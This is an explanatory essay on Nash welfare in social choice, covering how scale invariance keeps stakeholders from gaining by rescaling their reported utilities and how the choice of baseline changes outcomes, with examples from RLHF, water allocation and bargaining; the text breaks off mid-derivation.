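# Nash welfare and strategic reports: why rescaling one's utility gains nothing, and why the choice of zero still matters

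## Background: combining several people's utilities when they may misreport them

Nash welfare scores an outcome that affects several people by taking the geometric mean of their utilities. Each person's utility is how well they do, measured from some level that counts as zero. For n people, the score is the nth root of the product of their utilities. The idea comes from welfare economics and is named after the mathematician John Nash. Economists use it to divide goods and to model bargains. More recently, machine learning researchers have used it to train a single system on the preferences of groups that disagree.

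A designer picks one outcome that affects several stakeholders. The designer cannot observe how much the stakeholders value each possible outcome and has only the utilities they report. The stakeholders know that their reports will influence the choice.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's comparisons between possible outputs. Half of a population gives options A, B and C the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. A developer who pools all the comparisons learns nothing, because the two halves cancel out. Adding the two groups' rewards doesn't help either, because every option totals 1. Multiplying them gives 0 for A, 1/4 for B and 0 for C, so the developer picks B, the compromise. Zhong and colleagues assume that nobody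 gives feedback strategically. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption because people who rate a language model's answers might slant their ratings to promote a narrative they favor.

### What a utility number means

The designer needs cardinal utility, not just a ranking of the options. Cardinal utilities are numbers whose differences show how much better one option is than another. The usual way to get them is to look at choices between gambles, an approach that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in 1944.

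An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how it works. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. We offer this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the probability of Cardiff until they like both offers equally. If that probability is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok therefore gets 3/4 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5.

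Multiplying the first set of numbers by 4 and adding 1 gives the second, and both describe the same choices among all lotteries. In general, if a function u represents someone's choices under risk, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Here a sets the scale and b moves the zero, and the person's behavior doesn't determine either.

This freedom affects only some comparisons. In both versions, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third as large as the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok. But Bangkok is worth 75% of Cardiff in the first version and 80% in the second, so such a percentage is meaningless until someone specifies which outcome counts as zero.

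Comparing utilities between people is harder still. Two travelers could make identical choices over every lottery, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely prefers it to worse options. Economists have long argued over what to do about this, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. Kenneth Arrow held in 1951 that comparing utilities between people has no meaning, while John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that one can compare them and should add them up. The difficulty also depends on the problem. Moulin points out in *Cardinal Welfarism* that the distance from someone's home to a fire station is an objective fact, whereas a taste for cake has no common measure. If the designer can measure utility in meters, nobody gets to choose a scale, so misreporting matters most for tastes.

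### A family of averages

Most of the standard ways to combine utilities belong to one family, the power means. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, write it for n people with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$ as

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent p sets how much weight the worse-off get. An example adapted from Moulin shows the differences. Ten people share a room with one radio. Six like only the first station, three like only the second, and one likes only the third. Each person's utility is the share of time their station is on.

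| p | Average | Value when two people have 1 and 4 | Best split of radio time among the three stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic mean (utilitarian) | 2.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0 | geometric mean (Nash) | 2 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 1.6 | about 47%, 33%, 19% |
| −∞ | minimum (egalitarian) | 1 | a third each |

The values in the third column fall as p falls. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) includes the general result that, for positive utilities, a lower p never gives a higher average.

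The formula is undefined at p = 0, where 1/p has no value, but its limit as p goes to zero is the geometric mean. Moulin gives the approximation $u^p = e^{p \ln u} \approx 1 + p \ln u$ for p close to zero. Averaging over everyone gives about $1 + pL$, where L is the mean of the logarithms. Raising this to the power 1/p gives $(1 + pL)^{1/p}$, which tends to $e^L$, the geometric mean, as p goes to zero. When p is a large negative number, the smallest utility produces by far the largest term in the sum, so the average approaches the minimum.

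Moulin derives the power means from a few requirements. People whom a choice leaves unaffected should have no influence on it. Expressing everyone's utility in the same new unit, such as cents instead of dollars, should make no difference. Shifting utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged and the gap between them smaller, should never count as a loss. Among continuous rankings that treat everyone alike, only the power means with p at or below 1 meet these requirements. When p is above 1, inequality raises the score: with p = 2, giving all the utility to one person beats sharing it. *Optimal Voting* (2026), which uses the family to compare voting rules, includes the extreme where only the best-off person counts, but mainly as a special case.

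The requirement about units is weaker than scale invariance. It covers only a change of unit that everybody makes together, and every power mean satisfies it. Scale invariance also covers a change that one person makes while the others keep their units, and the geometric mean is the only power mean that satisfies it.

Nash welfare can be written as a product, a geometric mean or a sum of logarithms. When utilities are positive, the same outcome maximizes all three, because taking the nth root or the logarithm of a positive number preserves order. The logarithms are convenient in the radio example, where the designer maximizes $6 \ln x_1 + 3 \ln x_2 + \ln x_3$ with the three shares adding up to 1. At the best split, an extra minute must add the same amount to this sum whichever station gets it, so $6/x_1 = 3/x_2 = 1/x_3$, and the shares are proportional to the numbers of fans.

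All of this requires positive utilities. If one person's utility is zero, the product is zero however well the others do. Two negative utilities multiply to a positive number, so an outcome that is terrible for both people could score as a good one.

An outcome that maximizes the product of utilities, with everyone's utility above zero, is Pareto optimal. No feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, because its product would be larger. Maximizing the minimum utility doesn't guarantee this, since (1, 1) and (1, 5) have the same minimum. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, though, because giving everything to one person usually satisfies it.

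### From a bargain to a welfare function

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from a chance to cooperate. He set each person's utility to 0 at the outcome without cooperation, which fixed the zero but left each person's scale open. He then required that no other available bargain be better for both, that the solution stay the same if some of the other bargains become unavailable, and that the two gain equally if the situation is symmetrical. Only the bargain that maximizes the product of the two gains satisfies these conditions. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned the product into a welfare function for a whole society. As Gonczarowski and Segev describe it, they replaced the failed negotiation with an imagined state that is among the worst for everyone, such as the death of all members of the society, and multiplied people's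 gains over that state. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms to systems that learn from several reward functions. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes the Nash equilibrium as having little or nothing to do with these ideas, despite the shared name.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine small goods between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities that Nash lists, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Jack gets the ball even though its listed value is 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the sum would rise from 17 to 18 but the product would fall to 56. However, Nash calls the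 utility functions arbitrary, so the listed values don't show that Bill values the ball more than Jack does. If all of Jack's numbers were tripled, Jack would have to get the ball to maximize the sum, but the trade with the largest product would stay the same.

### Three ways to misreport

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, so neither can misreport them successfully. A designer who relies on reports can be misled. Suppose one stakeholder wants option A and has true utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for options A, B and C. A second stakeholder honestly reports utilities of 2, 8 and 10.

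| First stakeholder's report (A, B, C) | What changed | Largest sum | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | nothing | B | B |
| 20, 10, 0 | scale: everything doubled | A | B |
| 6, 1, −4 | zero: raised by 4 | B | A |
| 10, 2, 0 | relative value: B marked down | A | A |

Doubling every number helps the first stakeholder under the sum but not under the product, because it doubles all the products alike. Raising the zero helps only under the product. It takes the same 4 points off every option, which leaves the order of the sums unchanged but makes the stakeholder's gain from B look so small that the product favors A. Marking down B works under both objectives. Each successful misreport gives the first stakeholder a true utility of 10 instead of 5.

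Unlike the changes of scale and zero, the change in relative value misrepresents the stakeholder's preferences. The stakeholder is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. The doubled report and the report with the raised zero both imply this indifference. Both accurately describe the person's choices under risk, so no record of those choices could reveal the change. The report that marks down B falsely implies that a one-in-five chance of A, with C otherwise, would be as good as B. A designer could in principle detect this by offering gambles, though a stakeholder who knows what the gambles are for can fake those answers too. Brânzei and colleagues treat such feigned interests as a well-known weakness of markets that compute the Nash outcome from buyers' reported valuations.

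A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In RLHF the reports are noisy comparisons, so Kleine Buening and colleagues require that a person's expected reward be at least as high when the comparisons follow that person's true reward function as when they follow any other. They prove that neither the sum-maximizing version of Zhong and colleagues' method nor MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the minimum, meets this condition. Nash welfare also fails the general definition, because a person can gain by marking down B. Scale invariance is a much narrower property. It ensures that no one gains by doubling their numbers, but it doesn't prevent gains from moving the zero or marking down B.

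## Testing whether an objective ignores scale

A designer can test an objective for scale invariance by multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant and checking whether the best outcome changes. Suppose outcome X gives two people utilities (4, 2) and outcome Y gives them (3, 5). Person 1 prefers X, but Y has the larger sum, minimum and product, so Y is the better outcome under all three objectives. Person 1 then reports the same preferences on a different scale.

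| Person 1's utilities | X | Y | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as given | (4, 2) | (3, 5) | 6 against 8: Y | 2 against 3: Y | 8 against 15: Y |
| multiplied by 10 | (40, 2) | (30, 5) | 42 against 35: X | 2 against 5: Y | 80 against 150: Y |
| divided by 10 | (0.4, 2) | (0.3, 5) | 2.4 against 5.3: Y | 0.4 against 0.3: X | 0.8 against 1.5: Y |

Person 1 can get their preferred outcome under the sum by multiplying their reported utilities by 10, and under the minimum by dividing them by 10. Any multiplier above 3 would be enough for the sum, and any divisor above 1.5 for the minimum. Neither multiplying nor dividing helps under the product.

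If an objective fails such a test once, it isn't scale-invariant. Passing once proves little, since another factor or another pair of outcomes might give a different result. For the product, a short proof covers every case. Let $u_j(x)$ be person j's utility in outcome x, measured from a baseline of zero. If person i multiplies all their utilities by c, the product for outcome x becomes

$$u_1(x) \cdots c\,u_i(x) \cdots u_n(x) = c \prod_{j=1}^{n} u_j(x)$$

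Rescaling multiplies every outcome's product by the same factor c, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. This also holds when several people rescale by different factors, because those factors multiply into a single constant.

The proof requires each person's baseline to scale with their utilities. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) sets the baseline at the person's expected utility from a random assignment. Multiplying all their utilities by c multiplies this expectation by c, so every gain over the baseline is multiplied by c as well. If the designer entered the baseline as a fixed number, the gains would not all change by the same factor, and the ranking could change.

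The proof also doesn't cover software that only approximates the maximum product. Aldridge gives an example with two agents in which doubling one agent's report makes a matching algorithm switch from an allocation with positive Nash welfare to one with zero Nash welfare, although the optimum stays the same. Aldridge's remedy is to divide each report by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, before the algorithm uses it. A designer should therefore run the test on the finished program as well as on the formula.

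Rescaling also preserves the ratio between two products, so Y's product is 1.875 times X's in every row of the table. This matters to a designer who wants to measure how much welfare a system loses. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) compares the best attainable welfare with the welfare in the worst equilibrium among self-interested players. In its two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.625 if welfare is the sum of payoffs, but stays at 2.25 if it is the product.

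### Rescaling at other exponents

For p other than zero, the power mean depends on the sum of everyone's utilities raised to the power p. When person i multiplies their utilities by c, that sum becomes

$$c^{\,p}\,u_i^{\,p} + \sum_{j \neq i} u_j^{\,p}$$

Multiplying person i's utilities by $c$ produces the same ranking as leaving them unchanged and giving person i a weight of $c^p$, with everyone else's weight at 1. At p = 0 the objective is the sum of logarithms, so the factor only adds the constant $\ln c$ to every outcome's score, and person i's weight stays at 1.

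| Exponent p | Weight when c = 10 | Weight when c = one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1.26 | about 7.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.000000001 |

Giving person i extra weight can help them and never hurts them. Without the extra weight, the original choice scored at least as high as any outcome that person i likes less. Person i's term is higher at the original choice, so the extra weight puts it strictly ahead of those outcomes, and the choice cannot move to one of them.

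Inflating one's utilities therefore helps when p is positive. When p is negative, inflating reduces the person's weight and deflating increases it, because the objective puts most weight on people who appear badly off. With p = −1, dividing one's utilities by 10 gives a weight of 10.

In the example, person 1 can get X at p = 1 by multiplying their reported utilities by more than 3. At p = 0.1 the factor must exceed about 98,000, and at p = −1 person 1 must divide by more than 3.6. An exponent close to zero requires more extreme rescaling, but this doesn't prevent manipulation if people can report any number. If there are finitely many outcomes and someone has a single favorite, they can secure it with a large enough factor at any positive p, or a small enough positive factor at any negative p. If everyone does this, the result depends on who rescales the most.

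Scale can be a problem for designers even when nobody reports strategically. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Fan, Peng and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose AI system neglects some customers. When engineers increase the rewards for deliveries to those customers, the system starts to neglect others. Fan and colleagues instead train systems to maximize Nash welfare, and note that the relative scales of the rewards then need no tuning. Their objective averages Nash welfare over random runs, but a constant factor can be taken outside the average, so the proof still applies.

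The engineers also can no longer favor a customer by enlarging that customer's reward. A designer with a good reason to favor someone can instead put an exponent on that person's utility. With an exponent of 3 on person 1's utility, X scores 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 and Y scores 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 135, so Y still wins. With an exponent of 4, X wins by 512 to 405. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests such exponents for people with larger entitlements, or for a representative who speaks for many people. The designer sets the exponents, and no one can change them by reporting on a different scale.

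### Why proportional gains decide the outcome

A small change $du_i$ in person i's utility changes $\ln u_i$ by about $du_i / u_i$, which is the change as a fraction of what person i already has. At the outcome with the highest Nash welfare, no feasible small change can make the sum of these fractions positive:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{du_i}{u_i} \le 0$$

A 10% gain for one person therefore offsets a loss of about 10% for another. The balance is only approximate for changes of this size, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. The loss that exactly offsets a 10% gain is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

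Moving from X to Y reduces person 1's utility by a quarter and multiplies person 2's by 2.5. Nash welfare rises, because 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.875. If person 1 reports 40 and 30 instead of 4 and 3, their utility still falls by a quarter, so Nash welfare rises by the same factor. The sum of utilities also rises under the first report, since person 1 loses 1 and person 2 gains 3. Under the second report, person 1 loses 10 and person 2 still gains 3, so the sum falls.

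*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) considers farmers who benefit from irrigation water at different rates that no regulator can measure well. Say the regulator can divide the water in any proportion between two farmers with equal rights to it, one of whom gains 10 per unit and the other 1. Maximizing the sum of their benefits gives all the water to the first farmer. Maximizing the minimum gives the first farmer one eleventh of it, so that both benefit equally. Maximizing the product splits the water equally, because the 10 multiplies the product for every possible split and so doesn't change which split is best. A farmer would therefore want to overstate their benefit per unit under the sum and understate it under the minimum, but would gain nothing from doing either under the product.

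If the farmers' water rights differ and the regulator uses them as exponents, the product is largest when each farmer's share of the water matches their share of the rights. Shilov and Elokda's team note that many water authorities already allocate this way.

### Independence of scales and of zeros

Scale invariance can be stated as an axiom called independence of individual scales. It requires that the ranking of any two outcomes stay the same when each person's utility $u_i$ is multiplied by a positive constant $c_i$, which can differ from person to person. Independence of individual zeros requires the same when any constant $b_i$ is added to each $u_i$ instead.

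Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, gives a reason for each axiom. The first is reasonable because people may measure their utility in different "currencies". The second is reasonable because people may have started from very different positions before the decision, in which case it makes sense to count only what each gains or loses.

Within the power-mean family, only p = 0 satisfies the first axiom and only p = 1 satisfies the second. For any p other than zero, person 1 can choose a factor that makes X win over Y, so the first axiom fails. The product (p = 0) satisfies the first axiom by the proof above.

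The objective with p = 1 passes the second axiom because adding $b_i$ to person i's utilities raises the sum of every outcome by the same amount. But if person 2 adds 10, X becomes (4, 12) and Y becomes (3, 15). The products are 48 and 45, so X wins. A large enough addition makes X win at every p below 1, because person 2's gain of 3 counts for less as their starting level rises. At p above 1, person 1 can make X win by adding enough to their own utilities.

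No power mean satisfies both axioms, so a designer who uses one must choose whether it should ignore shifts of zero or changes of scale. The same choice arises outside this family. Endriss reports that, under mild technical conditions, the sum is the only ranking that satisfies independence of zeros, respects unanimous preferences and meets Moulin's requirements about equal treatment, unaffected people and transfers. If independence of scales replaces independence of zeros, the product is the only such ranking.

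### What the designer can compare

These axioms belong to a line of work that began with Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a social ranking. The rule had to follow unanimous preferences, rank any two outcomes without reference to a third, and let no single person dictate the result. He proved that no such rule exists when there are three or more outcomes.

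The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that Arrow's rules used too little information. Sen replaced individuals' rankings with utilities and specified which changes to those utilities must not affect the social ranking. Treating more changes as meaningless leaves fewer possible objectives, and later work by Kevin Roberts and others established which ones remain. The table follows the classification that Hall and colleagues use, restated for utilities instead of costs.

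| What the designer can compare between people | Changes that must not matter | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| who is worse off, but not by how much | any increasing change that everyone makes together | the minimum |
| gains and losses, but not levels | a common scale with separate zeros | the sum, possibly weighted |
| gains, losses and levels | a common scale with a common zero | the average, with an adjustment for inequality |
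| nothing | separate scales and separate zeros | one person's utility, or Nash welfare with a benchmark |

The first row also requires equal treatment and a mild preference for helping the worse-off. Without that preference, the designer could maximize the utility of the median person, or even of the best-off.

The last row describes utilities that come only from choices under risk. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why such detailed information still brings back dictatorship. If scales and zeros are arbitrary, the only meaningful facts are comparisons within one person, such as a move from A to B being worth twice as much to them as a move from B to C. A comparison like this involves at least three outcomes, but Arrow's condition lets the rule look at only two at a time. With just X and Y in view, person 1 could replace 4 and 3 with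 any other two numbers in the same order.

A benchmark outcome solves this by serving as the third point in every comparison. Person 1's gain over the benchmark is 4/3 as large in X as in Y, and person 2's is 2/5 as large. Neither fraction depends on anybody's scale or zero. Multiplying them gives 8/15, which is less than 1, so Y wins. The designer has to pick the benchmark, but Hall and colleagues think engineers usually have a natural candidate, such as a fallback policy or no service at all. If the zeros are fixed and only the scales can vary, the product needs no additional benchmark.

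Another popular remedy is to normalize everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them up. This removes the effect of both scales and zeros, but it makes the ranking depend on each person's best and worst outcomes. Adding a third outcome Z to the example, worth 0 to both people, gives totals of 1.4 for X and 1.75 for Y on the new scale. If person 1 then claims that Z is worth 3, the same as Y, X still totals 1.4 but Y drops to 1, so X wins. Hall and colleagues warn against normalizing by range for this reason. Nash welfare has the same weakness, but only at one outcome, the benchmark, which the designer chooses openly and in advance.

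Hall and colleagues apply the classification to rooftop solar panels that produce more power than the grid can take. If the owners have identical installations and tariffs, a lost unit of output means the same to each of them, and the operator can minimize the total loss. If the operator can tell only who suffers most, the sensible goal is to limit the worst loss. If the owners differ in ways that the operator cannot verify, Hall and colleagues recommend Nash welfare, with a complete shutdown as the benchmark.

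### The objection from lost intensity

A person may report larger numbers because they care more. The product is the same whether the larger numbers are sincere or exaggerated, so Nash welfare discards true differences in intensity along with false ones.

Ignoring scale can reduce the total gain, as when two drivers want the last place in a priority lane. The place is worth 10 to one of them, who is rushing to a hospital, and 1 to the other. If the first driver gets it with probability q, the product of their expected gains is 10q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2, so the designer tosses a coin. The drivers then gain 5.5 between them on average, compared with 10 if the first driver always got the place. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* endorses Nash welfare but acknowledges that in many one-time decisions Nash welfare ignores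 such differences and allocates at random.

The same article gives the standard reply that if priority depends on absolute urgency, drivers have an incentive to exaggerate, and soon everyone will claim to be rushing to a hospital. Any mechanism that gets truthful reports in such a setting should therefore be scale-invariant. The weight $c^p$ is the same whether the factor c is honest or invented. If p = 0.1 and no one may stretch their scale by more than a factor of 1,000, a liar could not quite double their weight, and the same limit would apply to someone who truly cared 1,000 times as much.

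The strength of this reply depends on why the designer can't compare intensities. Roberts distinguishes comparisons that have no meaning from comparisons that are meaningful but unavailable. If they have no meaning, the coin toss wastes nothing, because no fact makes one driver's need greater. Most people would find that hard to accept in the hospital case. If the comparisons are meaningful but unavailable, the coin toss does waste something, and Roberts notes that there are ways to estimate the missing information. In that case, the reply supports ignoring the drivers' own numbers, but not ignoring a call from the hospital.

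Hall and colleagues take a similar position on measurements, which people cannot misreport as they can their preferences. If an operator can read the cost of a lost unit of power from a contract, the case for discarding that information is weak. The case is strongest for tastes and private urgency, where the designer can rely only on what the person reports.

When decisions repeat, maximizing the product can take some account of how much each driver values the place in the priority lane, which it cannot do in a single decision. Suppose the place is worth 9 to the first driver on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and 5 to the second driver on both days. Tossing a coin each day gives each driver an expected gain of 5, for a product of 25. Giving the first driver Monday and the second driver Tuesday yields gains of 9 and 5, for a product of 45. Multiplying either driver's numbers by 100 would not change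 this choice, because it depends only on how each driver's value for Monday compares with their own value for Tuesday.

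## Choosing the zero

Nash welfare multiplies people's gains over their baselines, so moving a baseline can change which outcome scores highest. With both baselines at 0, outcome X = (4, 2) has a product of 8 and Y = (3, 5) has a product of 15, so Y wins. If the designer raises person 1's baseline to 2.5, person 1 gains 1.5 from X and 0.5 from Y. The products become 3 and 2.5, and X wins. The switch happens when person 1's baseline d passes 7/3, because (4 − d) × 2 is then larger than (3 − d) × 5.

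Person 1's preferences are the same in both cases. But with the higher baseline, person 1 loses two thirds of their gain in moving from X to Y, instead of a quarter, and the 2.5-fold increase in person 2's gain no longer makes up for that loss.

### How a baseline becomes a share

The effect is easiest to see when two people split one unit of a good and each values it in proportion to the amount. If person 1 gets x, person 2 gets 1 − x, and the designer maximizes

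$$(x - d_1)(1 - x - d_2)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the baselines. The two factors always add up to $1 - d_1 - d_2$, and two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. Setting $x - d_1 = 1 - x - d_2$ gives

$$x = \frac{1 + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

Each person gets their baseline plus half of what remains after both baselines are met. Equal baselines, whatever their level, produce an equal split. With baselines of 0.4 and 0, person 1 gets 70%. Person 1 gains 0.05 of the unit if their own baseline rises by 0.1 or if person 2's falls by 0.1.

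In a group of n people, each gets their baseline plus 1/n of the remainder. If one person's baseline rises by 0.1, the remainder shrinks by 0.1, but that person bears only 1/n of the loss. In a group of ten, they gain 0.09 and the other nine lose 0.01 each.

### Very low and very high baselines

Suppose the designer lowers both baselines from zero to −b. The product becomes

$$(u_1 + b)(u_2 + b) = u_1 u_2 + b\,(u_1 + u_2) + b^2$$

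The last term is the same for every outcome. When b is large, the middle term outweighs the first, and the ranking almost matches the ranking by the plain sum. For example, if one outcome has utilities (9, 1) and another has (4, 4), the even one wins by 16 to 9 when the baselines are 0. The uneven one has the larger sum, and it wins once b exceeds 3.5. At b = 100 it wins by 11,009 to 10,816. When b is this large, the original product affects the ranking only between outcomes whose sums are equal or very close. The same expansion works for larger groups.

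The result is the plain sum only if everyone's baseline is equally far down. If the distances are $b_1$ and $b_2$, the middle term is $b_2 u_1 + b_1 u_2$, a weighted sum in which a person's relative weight falls as their own baseline moves further down. Scale invariance still holds because someone who doubles all their utilities, baseline included, also doubles this distance and so halves their relative weight.

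A baseline close to the available outcomes has the opposite effect. The table keeps X = (4, 2), person 1's utility of 3 from Y, and person 2's baseline of 0. The last column shows the utility person 2 would need from Y for Y to win.

| Person 1's baseline | Person 1's gain from X | Person 1's gain from Y | Y wins if person 2 gets more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1,004 | 1,003 | 2.002 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.67 |
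| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 2.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 202 |

Person 1 has almost no influence in the top row, where Y wins if person 2 likes it even slightly more than X, but nearly has a veto in the bottom row.

### Candidate baselines

A case published by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite in 1955 shows how much depends on the choice of zero. Rawls (1958) made it famous by attacking it in *Justice as Fairness*. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and each disturbs the other. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke would rather have silence.

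The utilities below are invented to fit that description. Matthew and Luke each get a utility of 1 from playing alone and 0 from listening to the other. If Matthew plays on a share x of the evenings and Luke plays on the rest, the schedule is worth x to Matthew and 1 − x to Luke.

| What happens in an evening | Matthew | Luke |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew plays alone | 1 | 0 |
| Luke plays alone | 0 | 1 |
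| both play | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| neither plays | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The share formula then gives Matthew's evenings for any pair of baselines.

| Baseline | Matthew | Luke | Matthew's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| receiving nothing (no evenings of one's own) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| status quo, if Luke now plays every evening | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| each person's worst outcome | −0.2 | −0.4 | 60% |
| average of the four outcomes | 0.25 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
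| security level | 0.2 | 0 | 60% |
| what happens without cooperation | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| what each would threaten | 0.2 | −0.4 | 80% |

**Receiving nothing** is a suitable zero for dividing goods. The designer sets the value of an empty bundle at zero and needs to know only what each person's possible bundles are worth to them. Moulin (2002) calls the underlying view microwelfarist, meaning that it treats a person's utility from the allocation at hand as measurable separately from everything else about them. That keeps past advantages and bargaining power out of the calculation. It also means that a hungry person and a well-fed one start from the same zero when the designer hands out food. Many shared decisions have no empty bundle, such as the choice of a town's speed limit, which applies to every resident.

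**The status quo** requires a record of the current arrangement and each person's valuation of it. The record is often easy to check, and nobody loses from a change that keeps everyone above this baseline. But it protects whatever people already have. If Luke now plays every evening, any schedule that gives Matthew time takes it from Luke, so the schedule stays as it is.

The status quo may also be unavailable once talks fail. Kibris (2008) describes a country negotiating its import tariffs with the European Union while trying to join it. Without a deal, the old tariff stays but the accession process ends. The baseline is therefore the old tariff without the prospect of membership, which could be worse for the country than its position during the talks.

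Setting zero at **the worst available outcome** for each person requires a complete list of outcomes. It leaves everyone at or above zero and needs no theory of how people would behave. But an option nobody would choose can decide the result. With only X and Y on the list, the baselines are 3 and 2, and both products are zero. Adding an outcome worth (0, 0) makes Y win by 15 to 8. If the added outcome is worth (2.9, 0) instead, X wins by 2.2 to 0.5.

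Setting the zero at Kaneko and Nakamura's imagined catastrophe avoids this dependence on the list, since the catastrophe stays the same whichever options are open. However, the options in everyday choices are all far better than a catastrophe, so the objective comes close to a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose two people appear to care equally about a new park, but one rates death as twice as far below ordinary life as the other does. That person's wishes about the park get half the weight, which seems hard to justify.

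**The average over a uniform lottery** is the utility someone could expect if the designer drew an outcome at random. Computing it requires the full list of outcomes and everyone's utility for each. One attraction, which Aldridge points out, is that when the designer can satisfy all the baselines, the chosen assignment leaves nobody worse off in expectation than a random draw would. But the average depends on how the designer writes the list, because splitting one option into two near-copies doubles its weight.

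A baseline of equal chances at every item can also favor people who like more of the items. In *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, Aziz and Brown (2020) study lotteries that give five people one item each. People value items they like at 1 and others at 0. In one case, person 1 likes only the first item, person 2 likes the first two, persons 3 and 4 like only the second, and person 5 likes the other three. Person 1's baseline is 1/5 and person 2's is 2/5. Maximizing the product of gains over the baselines gives person 1 a 45% chance of the first item. Person 2 gets a 55% chance of it and a 10% chance of the second, so person 1 would prefer person 2's chances. With a baseline of zero for everyone, the first four people each get a 50% chance of an item they like, and none of them envies another.

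**The security level** is the most that a party can guarantee itself whatever the others do. To calculate it, the designer needs to know each party's possible actions and how that party values the results, but doesn't have to predict anyone's behavior. Matthew can guarantee 0.2 by playing every evening, and Luke can guarantee 0 by staying silent. The calculation assumes that the others would do whatever is worst for the party, even when that would hurt them too. A party with little control over its own situation therefore gets a low baseline, even if the others would treat it well.

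**The outcome of non-cooperation** is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own. To find it, the designer must know everyone's options and preferences and believe that people would act on them. Matthew does better by playing whether or not Luke plays, and Luke, who can't stop him, does better by keeping quiet. So Matthew plays every evening without an agreement, and no agreement can make both better off. This baseline is the most realistic as a forecast of what the two would do if left alone. But some situations have several equilibria, and the designer must then pick one.

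Parties may also choose what to threaten. Luke could announce that he will play every evening too unless they reach an agreement. He would hate to carry this out, but the threat raises his share from nothing to 20%. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) compares the threat and equilibrium baselines for compromises between agents in distant parts of the universe who can never communicate. Treutlein shows that bargaining from threats can leave a party worse off than the equilibrium would, as it leaves Matthew here. In larger groups, however, two parties who cooperate can harm a third, and sometimes every compromise that is better for everyone than the equilibrium would lead some subgroup to break away. Treutlein calls this a strong argument against the equilibrium baseline but leaves the choice open.

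Vartiainen (2007) cites a proof that no rule can satisfy the standard bargaining axioms if it uses only the feasible utilities, without a reference point. Vartiainen instead lets the rule select the reference point together with the outcome. Under a suitable set of axioms, the rule must select the pair with the largest Nash product. For Matthew and Luke, the reference point is then "both play", because they have the most to gain jointly from there, and Matthew gets 80%. The designer no longer has to choose the reference point, but the result is the same as the one from threats.

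### Baselines computed from the reports

A designer can enter a baseline as a number or name an outcome and look up its value in each person's reported utilities. The second method protects against more than changes of scale. If person i replaces every utility $u_i$ with $a u_i + b$, where a is positive, the value of the named outcome changes from $d_i$ to $a d_i + b$. The gain becomes

$$(a u_i + b) - (a d_i + b) = a\,(u_i - d_i)$$

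Subtracting the baseline cancels the constant b, leaving only a change of scale. The constant also cancels when the baseline is an average over several named outcomes, because the average shifts and scales with the utilities. Aziz and Brown use this cancellation for the uniform lottery.

Aziz and Brown's smallest example shows what the constant can do otherwise. Two people must receive one item each. Person 1 values the items at 3 and 2, and person 2 values them at 1 and 0. Both prefer the first item by one point, and their choices among lotteries would be identical. If person 1 gets the first item with probability q, the product of utilities measured from zero is

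$$(2 + q)(1 - q)$$

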